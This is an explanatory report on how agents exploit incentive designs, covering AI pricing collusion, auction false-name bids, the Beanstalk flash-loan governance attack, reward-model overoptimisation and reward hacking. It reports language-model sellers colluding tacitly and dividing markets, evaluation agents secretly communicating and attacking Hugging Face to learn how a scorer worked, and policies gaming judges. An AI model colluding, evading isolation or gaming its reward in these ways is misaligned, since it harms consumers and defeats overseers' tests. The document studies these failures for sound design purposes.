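GPT-5.2 kept prices well above the competitive level but earned less profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. Its average profit was only 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied considerably between firms, periods or runs. This is a single comparison between two models that differ in many ways, but in it, two years of progress didn't make the sellers collude more successfully.

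Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits barely changed its prices, although impatience should make collusion harder. The prompt gave no specific discount rate, so a very patient seller could have obeyed it and still colluded. Agents given this instruction also mentioned price wars more often in their notes, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such worries affected prices. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also lowered their prices for several periods after a rival cut its price, much as the Q-learning sellers had.

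The same researchers ran language-model bidders in first-price auctions and told them the lowest bid that would have won, which is the information that restored competition between Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners. When the prompt pointed out the benefit of low bids, each GPT-4 bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, and the seller got about 77%. When the prompt instead pointed out that high bids win more often, each bidder made 0.6%, and the seller got almost all of the value. So the remedy that worked on simple learners failed on more sophisticated ones under one of the two prompts. The researchers ran each prompt only 12 times, in March 2024.

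Information may have the opposite effect on language models. Bichler and colleagues tried several ways of connecting a model to a market. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every period kept prices high, even when the cheaper seller took every sale. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 periods competed until prices fell almost to cost. Of the changes tested one at a time in a related market, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

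The agents' notes suggest a reason. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and no rival prices. A Q-learning bidder uses information about its rival to find profitable bids it has missed, while a language model can also use that information to predict how the rival will react.

Agents that keep prices high are open to exploitation. When Fish and colleagues had agents with their two different prompts compete, the agent whose prompt mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more. Bichler and colleagues' full-history agent did worse against an algorithm called coin betting, which uses the rival's price to work out what every possible price would have earned. Coin betting stayed just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the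 agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell. A more capable agent can therefore break collusion, unless its rival can punish it for undercutting or pay it not to.

Agents can also collude tacitly by dividing markets rather than coordinating prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided several product markets without communicating directly. A rule that examines only the price of one product would not detect this.

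### A platform that learns to prevent collusion

A marketplace can fight collusion through its "buy box", the part of a page that shows shoppers which offers they can buy. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), Brero, Mibuari and colleagues trained buy box rules that set a maximum price and hide any seller who charges more.

The search used the two loops typical of automated design. Two Q-learning sellers adapted to a rule for 50,000 steps, and the system then scored the rule by how much shoppers benefited over the next 30 steps. Training took 50 million steps in total. The sellers had the same costs and products as in Calvano and colleagues' market, but could choose from only five prices between 0.95 and 2.1. Under the learned rules, the sellers nearly always chose the lowest price above their cost. Shoppers did better than under hand-written rules that showed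 only one seller, such as the cheaper of the two.

Under the simplest rule, the platform hides any offer priced above a fixed limit, set just above sellers' costs. Brero and colleagues prove that pricing near cost is then an equilibrium. The limit restrains even sellers who communicate, because shoppers won't see a higher price even if the sellers agree on one. But the platform has to know the sellers' costs. If the limit is 1.01 and costs rise from 1 to 1.38, no seller can make a profit.

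Brero and colleagues trained flexible rules, whose limit depends on the prices sellers currently charge, and sometimes replaced those prices with random ones while scoring the rule. They trained the rules on sellers with a cost of 1, then tested them on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. The flexible rule trained on random prices coped much better with the higher costs than the other rules did, and still reduced collusion considerably when costs were 1. Further experiments changed the Q-learning settings and let sellers restart their learning at different times. The "different behavior models" mentioned in the abstract appear to be variations on Q-learning. The main experiments did not include sellers that use deep learning or language models, or sellers that can communicate.

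Such sellers could exploit the flexible rule because its limit depends only on prices. The platform treats a seller with a cost of 1 the same as one with a cost of 1.67 if both charge 1.81, so two low-cost sellers could pass as high-cost ones by both charging 1.81, and the platform would show them to shoppers. The Q-learning sellers mostly failed to keep this up, perhaps because each could gain by undercutting the other. Sellers who could agree on a price and punish undercutting might succeed.

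## What happens when agents gain actions the designer did not model?

The sellers in that simulated marketplace could only choose one of five prices. A real seller could also open a second shop under another name, so that the two shops appear to compete. The simulated sellers would never have tried this, however well they learned, because the simulation had no such action.

A stronger search inside a simulator can't find an action that the simulator leaves out. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of research that studies games by simulating them, distinguishes three versions of a game. The restricted game contains only the strategies that researchers have included in their analysis. The base game contains everything an agent could do in the simulator. The underlying game is the real situation that the simulator imitates. An agent that plays better finds strategies in the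 base game that the restricted game left out, and a designer with enough computing power can look for them too. A new action, by contrast, exists only in the underlying game.

Exact certificates have the same limit. Guo and colleagues' certificates rule out every profitable false bid but don't cover any other action. RegretNet's misreport search changes one bidder's row in the table of bids and treats the other rows as belonging to other people, so it doesn't test what a bidder could gain by registering twice and controlling two rows.

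### One bidder, two names

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied bids made under fictitious names, which they call false-name bids. They call an auction false-name-proof if each bidder's best choice is always to bid honestly under a single name.

Suppose a VCG auction sells two candlesticks. Ana values each at $6 and the pair at $12. Ben values the pair at $8 and a single candlestick at nothing. If Ana bids honestly under one name, she wins both. Without her, Ben would have won the pair and had $8 of value, so she pays $8 and gains $4.

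Now suppose Ana registers under two names and bids $6 for one candlestick under each. Both bids win. Without the first bid, Ben would have won the pair, which he values at $8, and the second name would have won nothing instead of a candlestick valued at $6. The first bid therefore costs the other bidders a net $2, which is the price charged to the first name. The second name is also charged $2, so Ana gets both candlesticks for $4 and gains $8.

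She can do better still by bidding $8 under each name, which wins her both items for nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom's two small companies got the same result by agreement, but Ana can do it alone with a second e-mail address. Her regret is zero if the strategy set contains every bid under one name, and $8 if it also contains bids under two.

Exaggerating is risky. If Ben's true value were $15, Ana's two $8 bids would win, and she would pay $7 each for candlesticks she values at $6. Splitting an honest bid is safe against a rival who wants only the pair, but it can backfire against others. Suppose Ben values either candlestick at $5 and has no use for a second. Ana pays $5 for both if she bids under one name, but $10 if she bids under two, because each name keeps Ben from winning a candlestick and so pays $5. Yokoo and colleagues prove that a VCG auction is false-name-proof whenever all bidders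 regard the items as substitutes in this way. The same condition stops losing bidders from profiting by lying together.

A seller might hope to find a better auction that handles every case. Yokoo and colleagues prove that there isn't one, if the auction must also give the items to the people who value them most. Their proof works with the numbers above:

- Suppose Ana wants only the left candlestick and Carla only the right, at $6 each, while Ben bids $8 for the pair. Ana and Carla should win. Ana would still have won with any bid above $2, so the auction can't charge her more than $2, or she would have a reason to bid less. The same applies to Carla.
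- Suppose instead that Carla is absent and Ana values each candlestick at $6. The auction can't charge her more than $4 for both, or she would pretend to be two people.
- Finally, suppose Ana values each candlestick at only $3. Ben should win, because $8 is more than $6. But if Ana claims to value each at $6, she wins both for at most $4 and gains at least $2. Honesty is therefore not her best choice.

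The seller has to give something up. It could sell the candlesticks only as a pair, in a second-price auction, where bidding under extra names gains nothing, but then Ana and Carla could never win one each. Checking identities would remove the action instead of making it unprofitable, but Yokoo and colleagues thought such checks were virtually impossible on the internet.

They describe false names as a very restricted kind of collusion, but a design that prevents one may not prevent the other. Suppose two bidders prefer different items, and each values their favourite at $10, the other item at $9 and both together at $18. The items are substitutes, so false names don't help. If both bidders are honest, each wins their favourite, pays $8 and gains $2. If each pretends to want only their favourite, each still wins it but pays nothing and gains $10.

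The reverse can also happen. Suppose a seller sets a fixed price for one item and picks the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. A group can't profit by lying together. But if ten people want the item, one of them can raise her chance of getting it from 10% to 53% by entering under ten names.

### Buying everything on the first day

When a game is complicated, designers may misjudge which permitted actions will benefit players. The Trading Agent Competition, an international contest for trading programs, introduced a supply-chain game in 2003. Six programs competed as PC manufacturers, buying components from suppliers and selling assembled computers to customers.

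*An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, by Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, describes how the players and the rules changed. During the early rounds in 2003, entrants noticed that components were cheapest on the first day, when suppliers had all their capacity free. Most programs soon placed very large orders that day, before they had any information about customer demand. In one semi-final, every program bought aggressively and lost money on average.

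The organisers wanted the game to test other skills, such as scheduling a factory and adjusting stock as news arrived. For 2004, they changed how suppliers set prices, divided the customer market into segments and introduced a charge for storing components. They expected these changes to make early buying less attractive. But early buying remained very high in the qualifying round, so they raised storage costs fivefold. Even then, agents ordered 14% more components on the first day than they had in 2003, excluding games in which one agent blocked the others' orders.

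Kiekintveld and colleagues investigated whether the agents were making a mistake. Over six months, they ran 2,670 simulated games in which every player was a version of the researchers' program, Deep Maize. The versions differed only in the size of their first-day orders, set by a multiplier from 0 to 1.5. For each level of storage costs, the researchers looked for combinations of multipliers where no player seemed able to gain more than $2.5 million by switching to a different multiplier.

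At the tournament's average storage cost of 100% a year, the six multipliers in these combinations totaled about 3.0 to 4.5. A total of 3.0 commits a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. The real agents ordered somewhat more than the high end of that range, but large early orders were clearly a sensible response to the new rules.

In the simulations, higher storage costs reduced early buying. Kiekintveld and colleagues then looked for a cost that would bring the total below 2.0. Linear extrapolation suggested 320% a year. When they simulated that cost, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, only slightly lower than at 200%, and the agents almost always lost money. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, concluded that no reasonable setting was likely to have worked.

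These estimates are rough, because a tolerance of $2.5 million is large compared with the 2004 winner's average earnings of $10.3 million per game, and the researchers sampled only about a tenth of the possible combinations. But the failure at 320% doesn't depend on precise estimates. The number the organisers were adjusting had too little influence on the behaviour they wanted to change.

The multiplier also didn't account for an action that Kiekintveld and colleagues call pivotal in the 2004 final. An agent could request so much of a supplier's capacity that the supplier reserved it until the next day, leaving rivals who asked later with useless offers. Deep Maize had surprised the other entrants with this tactic in 2003. An earlier analysis found that the tactic could raise everyone's profits by disrupting the rush to buy early, so an action the designer didn't foresee isn't necessarily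 harmful.

The 2004 rules happened to make Deep Maize's version impractical, because it relied on accepting part of the blocked order at a low price, and such partial orders now cost a great deal. An agent called FreeAgent found another version. It blocked rivals only from the cheaper components and bought processors, which make up about half the cost of a PC's parts, on the first day like everyone else. It then paid more for the cheaper components than any of its rivals, but still won the final. Blocking was only part of the reason it won, since it also sold its PCs for more than its two closest rivals did. Deep Maize came fifth out of six, losing an average of $5.1 million per game, partly because it couldn't get enough of the parts that FreeAgent had blocked.

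### Borrowed votes

A new financial instrument can let people take an action that used to require great wealth. Many cryptocurrency projects let the holders of a token vote on how to change the project's software and spend its money. Cost is part of the protection against abuse, because an attacker would normally have to buy a large share of the tokens to outvote everyone else, and would then bear much of any loss the attack caused.

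Flash loans remove both obstacles. As *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) explains, the borrower provides no collateral but must repay the loan within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender doesn't need to know whether the borrower is rich or honest. Someone with little money can therefore borrow a large sum, use it, and return it within a single transaction.

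Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency intended to keep a steady price. Under its emergency procedure, a proposal to change its software could take effect after 24 hours if it had about two-thirds of the vote. Newly acquired tokens carried votes immediately.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that on 17 April 2022, once the 24-hour waiting period had passed, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion and used it to acquire roughly 80% of the voting power. The attacker then approved a proposal that transferred the project's funds to the attacker, and repaid the loan. All of this happened in a single transaction. Other holders had been able to read the proposal during the waiting period, but they had no warning of who would control the vote.

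The paper puts the loss at $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the project's developers, reports a loss of about $77 million in "non-Beanstalk user assets", so the larger figure probably includes Beanstalk's own currency.

The attacker didn't need to vote more cleverly than anyone else. The same rules might have worked for years among voters who had to use their own money, and a simulation that gave each voter fixed wealth would not have revealed the flaw.

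An outside audit didn't prevent the attack either. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk but later said the code in use during the attack differed from the code it had examined. The developers disputed this. If Omniscia was right, the audit did not show that the version attacked was safe.

Beanstalk could have protected itself against flash loans by counting only tokens that voters had held for some minimum time, since a flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction. But this would not have stopped every voter without a stake. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on token-governed organisations, mentions a cryptocurrency exchange that unexpectedly delegated the voting rights of tokens it was holding for its customers. An exchange may hold such tokens for months and still lose little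 if they fall in value.

### Which actions could a designer have listed?

Anyone running an online auction knows that people can have several e-mail addresses, so false names belong on the list from the start. The organisers of the supply-chain game could have found first-day buying by simulation, because it was an ordinary order within the rules. They knew about it by 2004 but misjudged how profitable it would remain after their changes.

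Flash loans were also a known danger in the field, but Beanstalk's developers had overlooked it. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* had described a flash-loan attack on another project's voting system two years before Beanstalk Farms called the flaw "previously-unknown". The Paypers, a payments news site, quotes the project's leaders as writing that Beanstalk "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of the vote.

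Designers can also anticipate an action but wrongly believe they have prevented it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it meant to isolate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a test of what each agent could gain alone would not have predicted.

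A designer can't list actions that don't exist yet. Someone who designed a token vote before flash loans existed couldn't have included them, but could have written down the assumption that nobody can control most of the votes without owning most of the tokens. Similarly, the false-name problem arises when a design assumes that each bidder has one name, and OpenAI's evaluation relied on agents being unable to communicate.

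A designer can test such an assumption without knowing how anyone would break it. In the simulation, the designer can give one voter 80% of the votes for a single step, let one bidder fill two rows of the table, or connect agents that are supposed to be separate, and then measure regret again. If regret rises sharply, the design depends heavily on that assumption, and the designer can decide whether to enforce it or change the rule.

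This works only for assumptions that the designer has noticed. For the rest, the designer needs either a guarantee that holds even for unknown actions, which some contracts provide, or a way to repair the design after a surprise. But attackers can exploit the repair mechanism too. Beanstalk created its emergency vote to fix problems quickly, and the attacker used that vote to take the money.

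## What happens to a fixed reward model as the policy trained on it is optimised harder?

A language model can already write any text, so it doesn't need new actions to game its incentives. Nobody can state exactly what makes an answer helpful, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, the language model can earn a high score by finding them.

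A reward model is an incentive design with one agent, the policy (here the language model in training). The reward model's score for an answer is the proxy reward, and the answer's actual quality is the true reward. The policy has no rivals to outbid or collude with, so the damage from optimising the proxy depends on which answers the policy can find.

### From comparisons to scores

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the usual procedure. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The reward model gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

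$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose it. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The comparisons used to train a reward model cover only a tiny share of possible answers, so the model has to extrapolate to the rest. If longer answers usually won those comparisons, it may learn that longer is always better.

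### Searching longer and searching better

A policy can get better at finding high-scoring answers either through more optimisation against the same reward model or by starting as a more capable model. A mediocre writer who submits a thousand drafts has searched longer than a good writer who submits ten, but isn't a better writer.

The simplest way to vary the amount of optimisation is best-of-n selection. The policy generates $n$ answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Unlike reinforcement learning, this leaves the policy unchanged.

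Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved the policy's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the new one. The formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become and averages it over the new policy's answers. If a policy originally gives answers A and B equally often, and after training gives A 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37. If it always gives A, the divergence is 0.69.

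The KL divergence for best-of-n is conventionally given as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for 60,000, so each further unit of KL requires almost three times as many answers.

### A stand-in for human judgment

Paying people to judge enough answers to trace a whole curve would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

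One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that best-of-$n$ selected as $n$ grew, using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels, or possibly a clam | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
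| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the sponge highest among ten answers, but scored a tornado highest among a hundred. Results for a single question are noisy, and the gold score for this one later recovers. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, and it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge.

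Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ is the gain in gold score over the original policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ mostly sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the gains erode. Both differ between the two methods.

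The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance to the peak. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

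Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n. (These numbers are illustrative, not fitted.) The true reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The gain in true reward is 1.25 at that point and falls to 1.16 with 60,000 answers.

For reinforcement learning, suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold score then peaks at $d = 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55, with a gain of 1.48. Best-of-n would need more than $10^{24}$ answers to move that far. This matches the pattern Gao and colleagues observed, in which reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n and peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. They conclude that KL is a good measure of optimisation within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

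The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They are less sure of the formula for reinforcement learning, which has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and so probably fails near that point.

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers suspect that this result depends on the training settings.

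### Why does the true reward fall?

Random error alone does not necessarily make the true reward fall as the policy is optimised harder. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for the true reward and 1 for the noise. The true reward then accounts for 4/5 of the variance in the proxy score, so on average 80% of any gain in the score is real. Selecting for a higher proxy score therefore raises the true reward by less than the score, but the true reward keeps rising however hard the search.

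Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model. As optimisation moves the policy away from its original answers, features such as length stop indicating quality.

Noise can also cause a decline if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. When the error was normally distributed, the true value of the selected sample kept rising. When the error was heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were much more common, the true value usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined.

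The true reward can follow other paths as the policy is optimised harder. A reward model that overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites a theoretical analysis in which the true reward can also fall immediately, or fall first and then improve.

The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on human comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, in which an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the policy has become to give it. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts with three such algorithms and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As they let the policy move further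 from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. When they let it move a long way, it often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so these data aren't enough to favour the logarithmic form.

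Rafailov and colleagues also give a small example of how such training can go wrong. There are three possible answers, A, B and C. One person preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and the data contain no other comparisons. A policy that gives A and B half the time each fits the data as well as possible. So does a policy that always gives C, which nobody judged, because the training objective depends only on how A and B compare.

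### Better reward models

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better in the 2022 experiments. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the reward model's size, but $\beta$ fell steadily as size increased. The height of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small fall in $\beta$ can raise the peak substantially. In the illustrative example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86 and moves it from $d = 7.4$ to $d = 10.3$.

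*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar advantage with more recent models. It trained a 7-billion-parameter (7B) policy against reward models of different sizes. With a 7B reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers, but answer length was much more stable with a 72B one.

More comparisons help as well. Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies were little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much new data helped substantially. They found no simple formula for the effect of more data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

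$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $k$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard deviations above the mean. A policy can't reliably do better than the best answer it has evidence about. The KL limit works similarly, because a small $K$ restricts how selective the policy can be.

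Data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. If 1% of all answers are relevant to any given question, the paper's exact upper bound rises from 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons to only 4.2 with 300,000, which is 500 times as much data.

Under the formula, for a fixed $M$, the achievable gain rises until $K$ reaches about $\log M$ and then stays level rather than declining. This is an upper limit for any policy, and a policy that optimises a flawed proxy can fall below it. The theory has no decline partly because the proof uses a proxy whose score for each answer is exactly the average true reward that the comparisons imply. The answers a policy selects are then, on average, as good as their scores, so optimising harder can't hurt. Real reward models lack this property, and Aouad and colleagues themselves warn that a KL budget growing faster than $\log M$ risks overoptimisation.

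In their experiments, a 70B gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this case barely distinguishes the two. The square root fit better for the larger proxies when labels were error-free. The fits use only the peak, so they don't test what happens beyond it. All the answers came from one fixed 4B model, so the experiments varied the amount of data and optimisation, but not the agent's capability.

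### A judge that is more accurate but easier to exploit

Many newer reward models are themselves language models that read two answers and state which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of judge for short stories: "Answer-Only" judges, which give a verdict at once, and "Thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning first. The researchers also trained the two differently, teaching Answer-Only judges to copy correct verdicts and using reinforcement learning for Thinking judges.

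Again, a larger "gold" model stood in for people. It had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes to predict which of two stories readers preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the stories set aside for testing. The smaller judges learned from the gold model's choices. During training, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose between them, and the policy became more likely to write stories like the winner. The researchers calculated the policy's Elo rating every ten steps for about 460 steps. A 400-point lead means the odds are ten to one that the gold model will prefer the higher-rated policy's story.

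Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges at every size, but policies trained by Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Further training could also make a judge worse at training policies. One Thinking judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version trained a better policy. This fits Fluri and colleagues' point that a low error on fixed data doesn't guarantee a good policy.

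The advantage of Answer-Only judges is less certain. The gold model is also an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may share their preferences. A different, larger judge preferred the stories from Answer-Only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. The gold model did not appear to penalise this repetition, but a person reading several of the stories might be bothered by it.

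### Do larger policies overoptimise more?

So far, the policy's capability has stayed the same within each comparison. If more capable agents were simply better at finding a reward model's errors, larger policies should reach the peak earlier and fall further.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The result held with a much larger proxy. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise faster, and they stress that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) says that Gao and colleagues also reported contrary internal findings, but the relevant footnote seems to concern how much data a reward model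 needs, not the size of the policy.

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, larger policies overoptimised less. The 1B model moved far from its starting point and deteriorated almost at once. The 6.9B model was more stable and, with one of the three algorithms, hardly overoptimised at all. The smaller model also relied more on simple features such as length. But in direct alignment the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model. The improvement may have come from the better reward model.

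*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found no consistent relationship between model size and overoptimisation. Under a training objective that rewards varied answers instead of penalising distance from the original policy, a 2.8B model overoptimised severely, while 1B and 6.9B models from the same family didn't collapse at similar KL divergences.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies ranging from 0.6B to 8B with a fixed 4B judge. With an Answer-Only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a Thinking judge, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but also the earliest, around step 130, and then declined. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training.

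The decline could be large. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B Thinking judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 502 at step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose by 163 points. At these ratings, the gold model would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time, while the judge would prefer the later version's about 72% of the time.

Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their results neither identify a mechanism nor show that a larger policy is harmful in itself. The positions of the peaks are only approximate, because there was only one run for each setting and ratings could change a lot in a few steps. In the run just described, the gold rating fell by 76 points in the last ten steps.

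The peaks are also measured in training steps, which don't separate the amount of optimisation from the agent's capability. An 8B policy might change more in each step than a 4B one and so reach the same point on the same curve sooner. In the 2022 experiments, however, the larger policy changed less per step. Raychev and colleagues' KL records are too incomplete to show which happened here.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* pairs different policies with different judges to try to separate a judge's own capability from the gap between policy and judge. It found no sign that policies were exploiting weaker judges' arithmetic mistakes. Such mistakes occurred in 10 of 40 cases under the smallest judge, 12 of 40 under the middle one and 9 of 40 under the largest.

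All these policies may be too weak to show what a much more capable one would do. Gao and colleagues thought their models couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might stop holding, perhaps abruptly, for models that can.

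## Do more capable agents game their rewards more?

More capable agents game their rewards more in some experiments and less in others, largely because the experiments measure different things. In some, researchers train agents on a flawed reward and observe what happens as the agents improve. In others, they give a finished model a flawed test that it never trained on. Many of these agents have more ways to cheat than the policies in the reward-model experiments, which could change their scores only by writing different answers. A coding agent, for example, may be able to edit the tests that grade its work. Researchers usually call all of this reward hacking, meaning that an agent gets a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.

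### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: motorway traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then measured a separate true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

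| Setting | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
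| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent drives a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

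Some made-up numbers show how stopping can raise the proxy reward, average speed, while making the average journey longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway. If the new car joins, all 21 travel at 90 km/h. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 100 km/h, and the average speed of all 21 is 95 km/h. On a 15-kilometre trip, everyone takes 10 minutes in the first case. In the second, 20 drivers take 9 minutes, but if the stopped car needs an hour, the average journey is 11.4 minutes.

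The switch from merging to stopping happened abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and they found phase transitions in four of the five cases where the true reward fell. A designer who tested only networks below that size would have seen no harm from the reward and no trend to extrapolate.

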